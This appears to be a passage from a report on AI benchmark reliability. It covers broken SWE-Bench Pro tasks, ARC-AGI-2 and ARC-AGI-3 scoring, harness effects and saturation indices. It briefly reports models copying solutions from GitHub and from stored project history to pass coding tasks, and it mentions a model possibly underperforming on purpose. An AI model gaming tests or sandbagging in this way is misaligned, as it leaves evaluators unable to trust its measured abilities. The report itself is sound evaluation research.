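The day after OpenAI's recommendation, Jonathan Gabor published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task has a test that only a wrong answer can pass. The original programmer mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", so the test expects "false" for the claim that 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. A commenter on the post who had checked the full set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had reported this to the benchmark's makers but received no reply.

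OpenAI's own review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task by reading the repository and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

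The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* quotes an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass, so a 30% fault rate does not limit scores to 70%. Engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' figure was 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves 23–25% of tasks with faults that could make correct work fail. If all of those were impossible, the ceiling would be about 75–77%, slightly below Mythos 5's score.

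Some high scores on Pro were also partly due to copying. Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in June 2026, after finding that some models had taken the answer from a project's stored history of changes. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro in this index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that replacing Pro raised the model's overall result from 65 to 76, which moved it past Claude Opus 4.8, at 73, and left it one point behind Claude Fable 5.

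### The makers' reply

The makers responded in October 2026 with a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. If a test required something that the instruction left out, they added it to the instruction rather than changing the test, and a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve it from the new text. If the fault was in the test itself, they generally dropped the task.

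The makers changed or removed 66% of the tasks in total, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. The largest group of repairs, covering 228 tasks, changed the grading software and the computing environment, for example by running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection. In 141 tasks, the tests had required something the instructions did not state.

The team also blocked internet access during the test. In an earlier check, a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When it could not access GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

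On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Each task was solved by at least one model, which is good evidence that none is impossible. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 about six, a difference too small to rank them by. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, which do not separate the top four systems either but do show differences further down the ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30 of the 51 and Astra solved 46, although the two tied on the rest of the benchmark.

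The jump from about 80% to 99% in four months reflects clearer instructions as well as stronger models. In one task, an app's name should appear as "Sample", but the old instruction led models to write "Sample.app". No system the makers tried solved it until they stated that the ending must be removed, and then all five did. More explicit instructions make a task easier as well as fairer. The newer models may also remember some of these public fixes from training. V2 is a better test of whether a model can carry out a precise specification, but models were already close to the maximum score when it appeared.

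Other researchers have repaired Pro separately. SWE-Bench Pro Verified revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow, according to Aggarwal and Hu. Aggarwal and Hu's own method flagged 35% of the original public tasks as overspecified, but they had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the method raised false alarms on Pro.

### What developers report now

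Developers have not agreed on a successor. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it named no replacement and called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still covers SWE-bench Verified, Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal, alongside the newer DeepSWE, FrontierCode, FrontierBench and ProgramBench.

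Some successors to SWE-bench test more than small Python repairs. According to the SWE-bench website, the Multilingual version has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and the Multimodal version has 480 tasks whose issues include visual material. ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, requires models to write whole programs from scratch.

FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, left the most room for improvement in the June results. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives scores of 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. The same models scored about 80%, 69% and 59% on SWE-bench Pro. FrontierCode's low scores do not prove that models cannot do the tasks. SWE-bench Pro's early scores were also low, partly because its tests rejected correct work.

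## What does ARC-AGI-2 measure, and how did its scores rise?

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require almost no knowledge, unlike the science questions of GPQA Diamond or the programming tasks of SWE-bench. AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, when the best models solved about 3% of it. By November 2026, the best score was 95.8%.

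### What a task looks like

Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be that objects fall, so shapes that float in the first grid of each pair rest on the bottom row in the second. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Language models receive each grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour.

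According to the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the puzzles rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. This follows from Chollet's view of intelligence, which ARC Prize summarises as "skill acquisition efficiency", or how little experience someone needs to become good at something new. The skill of a chess program trained on millions of games reveals little about how fast it could learn a different game. Each ARC task therefore has its own rule, which the test-taker must learn from only a handful of examples.

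### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

ARC-AGI-1 was partly solvable without much reasoning. Entrants in a 2020 competition collectively solved 49% of its private tasks, mostly with programs that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. The organisers also reused the same 100 private tasks in four competitions up to 2024. They disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores, each of which gave entrants a small clue about what worked on those tasks.

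ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in one task. In one example, the test-taker must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, the test-taker must stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. Some tasks define their own symbols. A coloured rectangle with three holes can mean that every shape with three holes should take that colour.

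Scores were much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 but 3% of ARC-AGI-2. The score of the system that won the 2024 competition fell from 56% to 2.5%. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper treats scores below 5% as noise, so at first the benchmark could hardly rank models.

### What counts as human level

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people from many professions, in 90-minute sessions. Participants earned $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Neither their occupation nor their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted their performance, which supports the claim that the tasks don't depend on specialist knowledge.

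This study produced four different figures that someone could call the human score:

| Human figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts |
| 75% | Average share of people who solved a given test grid, among those who tried it |
| 66% | Share of attempted tasks that the average participant solved |
| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded, including attempts at tasks ARC Prize later dropped |

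The 100% largely reflects how ARC Prize chose the tasks and is not any one person's score. ARC Prize kept a candidate task only if at least two participants had solved at least part of it. Between two and ten people tried each task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition. A task that two out of ten people solved could count towards the 100% as much as one that everybody solved.

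The human averages count any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a puzzle that someone skipped after ten seconds counted as a failure. Participants also varied considerably in speed and accuracy, so a model that beats the average may still be worse than the best people. In an average session, a participant tried only about 26 test grids, so the averages combine many people's results on different small samples.

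In December 2025, the best verified system scored 54%, below all four figures. Two months later, a score of 84.6% was above the three averages. Even 95.8% is below the 100% figure, though far above what a typical participant scored.

### How ARC Prize tests models

ARC-AGI-2 has a public training set and three test sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public test set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the model providers' servers. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which ARC Prize keeps for its yearly competition. ARC Prize divided the tasks among the three test sets so that average human accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

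ARC Prize requires providers to sign zero-retention agreements, which commit them not to keep the semi-private tasks. It calls the set "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. Models get no web search or other tools by default and must return the finished grid directly. ARC Prize runs the test once for each setting and spends at most $10,000 per run, or about $83 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at $77 per task, was close to that limit.

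A score of 95% on one run of 120 tasks has a standard error of about two points. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2%, a difference of two tasks, which is well within that uncertainty.

ARC Prize also verifies some open-source systems submitted by outsiders. It accepts their ARC-AGI-2 scores only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other, since a much higher public score would suggest that a system had learned the public tasks specifically. But three points is a very tight limit for sets of this size. If the tasks in each set were drawn at random, the gap for a system that solves half of such tasks would exceed the limit by chance nearly two times in three. For a system with a true success rate of 95%, it would do so about three times in ten. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this variation, but probably not by enough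 to make a four-point gap suspicious.

For commercial models, ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. The public tasks are the most exposed, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the gap would also narrow if both scores approached 100%, and practice on similar puzzles could raise both scores equally. A small gap is therefore weak evidence for or against a leak, and it doesn't show how much a model has practised on this type of puzzle.

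### From 3% to 95.8%

The 2026 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the February score, which IntuitionLabs took from a news site and which is therefore less certain. *Results* lists no costs, so the cost for DeepSeek's model comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. For 2025, the Grok 4 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, the Deep Think and Poetiq figures from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures from ARC Prize's December competition review (2025).

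| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | — |
| Mid-2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | $2–4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (newer version) | 84.6% | — |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | — |
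| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | — |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — |

Much of the variation in cost comes from how long a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one ARC task, but Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

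The 54% came from a refinement system, software that makes a model check and improve its own answers. The AI company Poetiq built it around Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 31% on its own at $0.81 per task. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program and has the model fix any errors. It then combines the results of several independent runs. ARC tasks suit this method because each program can be checked against the puzzle's example pairs. If a program turns every example input into the right output, it has probably captured the rule.

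The cost per task fell even faster than scores rose. In July 2026, DeepSeek's model scored higher than Poetiq's system had eight months earlier, at less than 1/700 of the cost per task. Readers who track only the best score would miss this drop in cost, which matters for judging how widely available an ability has become.

### The offline competition

ARC Prize's yearly competition has stricter conditions. Entrants' systems run without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page lists a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks. The final ranking uses the private set.

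The 2025 winner scored 24% at about $0.20 per task. Its builders, a two-person team from NVIDIA, fine-tuned a small language model with about 4 billion parameters on large numbers of artificial ARC-like puzzles that they generated. The system also used test-time training, adjusting the model's weights on each new puzzle's examples before answering. The team combined this model with components from the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times.

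ARC Prize set a target of 85% for 2026, which was to be the benchmark's last year in the competition (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). It released the results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and that four teams passed the target. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

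Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry used several copies of an open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The copies worked on a puzzle separately, each writing and testing programs that might reproduce the examples. Another component, the refiner, then inspected their solutions and revised the proposed answers.

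Frieder's team spent much of their effort making a model with 176 billion parameters fit on four modest graphics processors and finish within twelve hours. They removed parts of the network, stored much of the rest at three bits per number, and trained the smaller model to recover lost performance. One of the submissions they selected also used weights they had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices.

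### Better reasoning or more practice?

ARC-AGI-2 scores may have risen because models became better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, or because developers, deliberately or not, trained them on so many ARC-like puzzles that the test tasks were no longer unfamiliar.

ARC Prize believes the second explanation is at least partly right. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize thinks that training on the public tasks can help with the hidden ones because the two are so similar. It "cannot tell" whether such training was incidental or intentional, and it doesn't know how much it raised scores. Developers had a reason to care about their results,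 since all four major AI companies that ARC Prize lists had reported ARC scores when presenting new models that year.

Specialised systems also show that part of the benchmark can be solved without general ability. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program search that solved 13.33% of the public test tasks with no neural network and about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard in 2026. That is higher than any commercial model had scored by mid-2025, although nobody would call such a small model a better general reasoner than Grok 4.

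These results give no evidence that specialised training alone can get close to 90%. The 2025 winners trained specifically for these puzzles and reached 24%. A year later, Frieder's team reached 87% by starting with a much larger general-purpose model and having it write code. The two entries differ in many other ways, and Qwen's developers may have included ARC puzzles in its training data. Still, the comparison suggests that stronger general models contributed a lot.

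The competition result is also good evidence that leaked answers weren't the main cause of the rise. ARC Prize doesn't send the private tasks to commercial providers, yet an offline system solved 91.25% of them, close to the best commercial scores on the semi-private set. Familiarity with the type of puzzle could still explain both results.

General reasoning therefore probably improved a great deal, while practice on the format raised scores by an unknown amount. That uncertainty matters more for ARC-AGI-2 than it would for a test of knowledge, because by Chollet's definition a high score shows intelligence only if the model needed little experience to achieve it. Outsiders don't know how many such puzzles the leading models had seen. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% shows that it can infer complicated rules from a few small grids, but not how efficiently it learned to do so.

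### What ARC-AGI-3 tests instead

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the static puzzles with what it describes as novel environments resembling video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of actions it may take. Nobody tells it the rules, what the objects are or how to win. It has to find out by acting, remember what it has learned and plan ahead. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, gives the test-taker all the relevant evidence at the start.

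The scoring also takes account of how quickly the model learns. If people who had never seen the game needed h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, then *Memento 3* (2026) gives its efficiency on that level as

e = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 0.25 for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets about 0.11. An unfinished level scores zero. Because of the 1.15 cap, a model gains little by taking far fewer actions than the baseline.

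This scoring formula is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence, because each action counts as experience and wasteful exploration lowers the score. But the formula counts only moves in the game, not the computing done between them. Zeng and colleagues' software takes advantage of this by having the model write a program that simulates the game's rules and test plans in it before making a real move. The formula also can't account for games that a model encountered in training.

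Skill at ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles did not immediately carry over to ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though with only one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize uses.

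## How much does the way a test is run change the score?

According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's other harness. The 30-point gap came from the software around the model, mainly from which information it kept for the model between moves. Few tests are this sensitive, but every tester has to decide how to word the prompt, how long the model may reason, which tools it gets, how many attempts count and how much to spend. Each choice can change the score.

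### Prompts, sampling and hosting

Whoever runs a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond has few settings to choose besides the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. Epoch AI compared four widely used testing programs, whose default temperatures are 0, 0.5 or 1.

Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download. Its average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference, about 12 questions, was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Large prompt effects therefore seem unlikely for modern reasoning models on this kind of test. But the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a point or two, which is as large as the gap between the leading models.

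The choice of hosting company can matter more. Testers often rent access to downloadable models, and Epoch AI found that scores differed between hosts for every such model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as failures in this experiment. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high all gave the same result. Hosts also ran the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so the first independent scores for a new open model may be too low.

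### Harnesses, budgets and attempts

The harness matters much more when a task takes many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the best published score on that benchmark rose by six points in the six months to February 2026.

Even the interface through which the harness reaches the model can change the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax reports a 23-point gain on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user, from its own interface. Both companies benefit from promoting their interfaces, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

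Technical problems can also reduce the number of tasks a model is tested on. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 67% if the missing tasks counted as failures, which is how ARC Prize treats unfinished tasks in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

Spending more on computing usually raises the score, up to a point. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, using two levels of computing power at OpenAI's direction (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to Chollet's summary, quoted in Willison (2024).

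The number of attempts is easy to overlook in a headline score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on part of SRE-Bench, a test of working out how compiled software functions, is for success "within four attempts", as Willison notes. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

With p = 0.7, this comes to 99.2%. A model could therefore get the headline score and still fail three times in ten on the first try, and the first-try failure rate is what matters to someone who needs one reliable answer.

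### Why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous". It puzzled OpenAI too, because the company credits Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined some of Sol's games and traced much of the trouble to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

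The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. The record kept its earlier moves and the brief notes on them, but not the plans or deductions behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages, and Sol lost its early observations too.

OpenAI changed both settings to match the way it runs the model in its own products. It kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

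The tripling starts from 13.3% rather than 7.8% because OpenAI used the public games, and the 7.8% comes from the semi-private ones. The same difference means that Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can't settle which model is better. The Decoder reported that Sol beat Opus, but the Opus score comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. Sol still scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimates at 48%.

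### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives models from every provider the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

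| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

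With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. On the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points.

The strangest result is the 35.2% scored with no reasoning effort on the standard harness, which is twice the score at low effort. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

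More effort also tended to make the whole test cheaper, presumably because a model that figures out a game finishes it in fewer moves. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median for only the people who completed the level.

All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* allows for a single run. If ARC Prize had stopped Astra at the limit, Astra's scores could have been much lower. Claude Opus 4.8 had also gone over $10,000 in June, when it set a record of just 1.5%. In posts collected as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, ARC Prize said it would set a maximum cost per game.

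ARC Prize changed the standard prompt at the same time to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, so standard scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable either.

### Which harness gives the right score?

ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things, and it now reports results from both. The standard harness shows how models from different providers compare under the same conditions. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that alone. The adapter shows how well a model can do with the memory features its provider designed for it.

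For coding tests, Epoch AI similarly considers a shared harness usually good enough for comparing models, but says that measuring frontier capability requires leading products such as Claude Code. Giving each model a custom harness makes the models harder to compare and lets developers keep adjusting the harness until the score goes up.

But a shared harness affects some models more than others. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with newer figures from Faisal and from ARC Prize's results list. That list omits the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% score, but it was presumably the adapter, because Faisal reports 81.2% with the standard harness.

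| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. Models that write good notes to themselves probably score higher with the standard harness. That is a useful skill, but a model can be good at learning games without it, especially if its developer trained it to rely on its private reasoning.

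ARC Prize's policy is to test people and models in the same way as far as possible. By that standard, the adapter is arguably the fairer test, because people remember why they made their last move. The Decoder reports that Chollet also accepts general-purpose settings if all of a provider's customers can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

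Giving the model tools changes the test further. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human test-takers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

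### Headlines that mixed the two scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. News reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises that comparison, which the technology news site had published itself. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement in two months was 55 points, not 92.

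Astra's 99.9% needed both a better model and a suitable harness, so TNW's headline goes too far the other way. Sol had scored only 38.3% with the same kind of settings. That score was on the public games, which ARC Prize describes in its policy as harder than the semi-private ones, but the difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

Picking the best of several runs can also raise a published score. TNW reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The 99.9% score comes from high effort, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

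OpenAI also changed five other published scores after the launch, according to TNW's account of a Fortune investigation. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious, since scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

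### Why weak elicitation gives a lower bound

A model's capability on a test is its highest expected score across all settings that count as fair. Testers try only a few of these settings, so apart from luck, the best score they find can equal the model's capability but not exceed it.

A high score shows that a model can do the tasks, provided it didn't copy the answers and the harness didn't solve them for it. A low score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A model might also underperform on purpose, and the score alone wouldn't show this.

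Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, but Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, reports that it got 99.95% with the same model in its own harness. Strands Agents is advertising its product, and it presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private. Even so, if the result holds up, 30.2% was far below the limit of Opus 5's ability.

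A good harness can also raise a smaller model's score a lot. In the 2026 competition, Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, using an open-weight model on a single graphics processor. The system tested guesses about a game's rules in short series of moves. It saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code in files, which stayed available when the model's working memory filled up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 5.8% in ARC Prize's own October test. This comparison is rough because the two systems used different models and played different games, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the harness.

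Testers sometimes look for a plateau to judge whether they have reached a model's limit. ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard that the gains from longer reasoning typically level off. On the standard harness, Astra gained 16 points between medium and high effort, then 4.5 points from the next increase in effort and 3.4 from the last. From those results alone, a tester might have put Astra's limit in the sixties, but the same model could score 99.9% with a different harness.

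## When is a benchmark saturated, and how much of the ceiling is the test's own error?

GPT-6 Astra's scores levelled off in the low sixties on ARC-AGI-3 because of the harness. Scores can also level off because of faults in the test. Once models solve nearly every sound task, their remaining failures come from the broken ones, and on a chart this looks much like a limit in the models' ability. The clearest case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of them, and every model's score went up.

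### A measure of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the test allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. The definition doesn't include human performance, because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

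Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is 1 if the top five models tie, and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and values of 0.9 or more "very high".

The standard error here uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as 14 and MMLU's 14,042 count as about 118. Without this adjustment, a few very large benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. The choice therefore greatly affects which benchmarks count as saturated.

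| How the index treats the size of the test | Questions counted | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full number of questions | 198 | 0.03 | Low |
| Square root (the study's choice) | 14 | 0.77 | High |
| Size ignored | 1 | 0.98 | Very high |

When Akhtar and colleagues checked this, only 18% of their benchmarks kept the same label using the full number of questions, and 23% did when size was ignored. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The index is a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor guide to whether a particular benchmark has passed the saturation threshold.

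The index also leaves out half of the definition, which is how close models are to the benchmark's ceiling. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, which means the leading model is always at the ceiling. Five models scoring between 1% and 2% therefore get the same index as five scoring between 98% and 99%.

### What the saturated benchmarks had in common

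The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and from widely cited papers. Twenty-three researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties, and the analysis relates 14 of those properties to saturation, including age, number of questions, citations, answer format, language, who wrote the questions and whether the test set is public. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation.

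Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. When Akhtar and colleagues put the properties into one regression, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The result for the number of questions is partly circular, because the formula for the index includes that number. More questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index, even if the scores are identical.

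Akhtar and colleagues suspect that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated because developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, although they acknowledge that their data can't show the cause. Another possible explanation is that people wrote the older tests to challenge weaker models, so today's models would find them easy even if no developer had optimised for them.

The study's most quoted finding will probably be that private test sets do not prevent saturation, but this rests on four private benchmarks. At the overall saturation rate of 48%, four benchmarks would all be unsaturated about one time in 14, so chance could easily have explained the result even if none of the private ones had been saturated. The study found no sign that keeping test sets private helps, but it could hardly have detected a benefit.

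The evidence on expert curation is a little better. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The groups differed considerably in age, though, and some expert-built benchmarks have not lasted. Akhtar and colleagues single out ARC-AGI for its durability, but by November 2026 the leading models' scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, were two tasks apart. GPQA, also written by experts, lasted about two years.

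Two thirds of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked test data. These benchmarks were more saturated than the rest but also 20 months older on average, so a cross-sectional study can't show how the problems affected scores. Measuring that effect requires a benchmark whose makers fixed it and scored models again.

### FrontierMath before the audit

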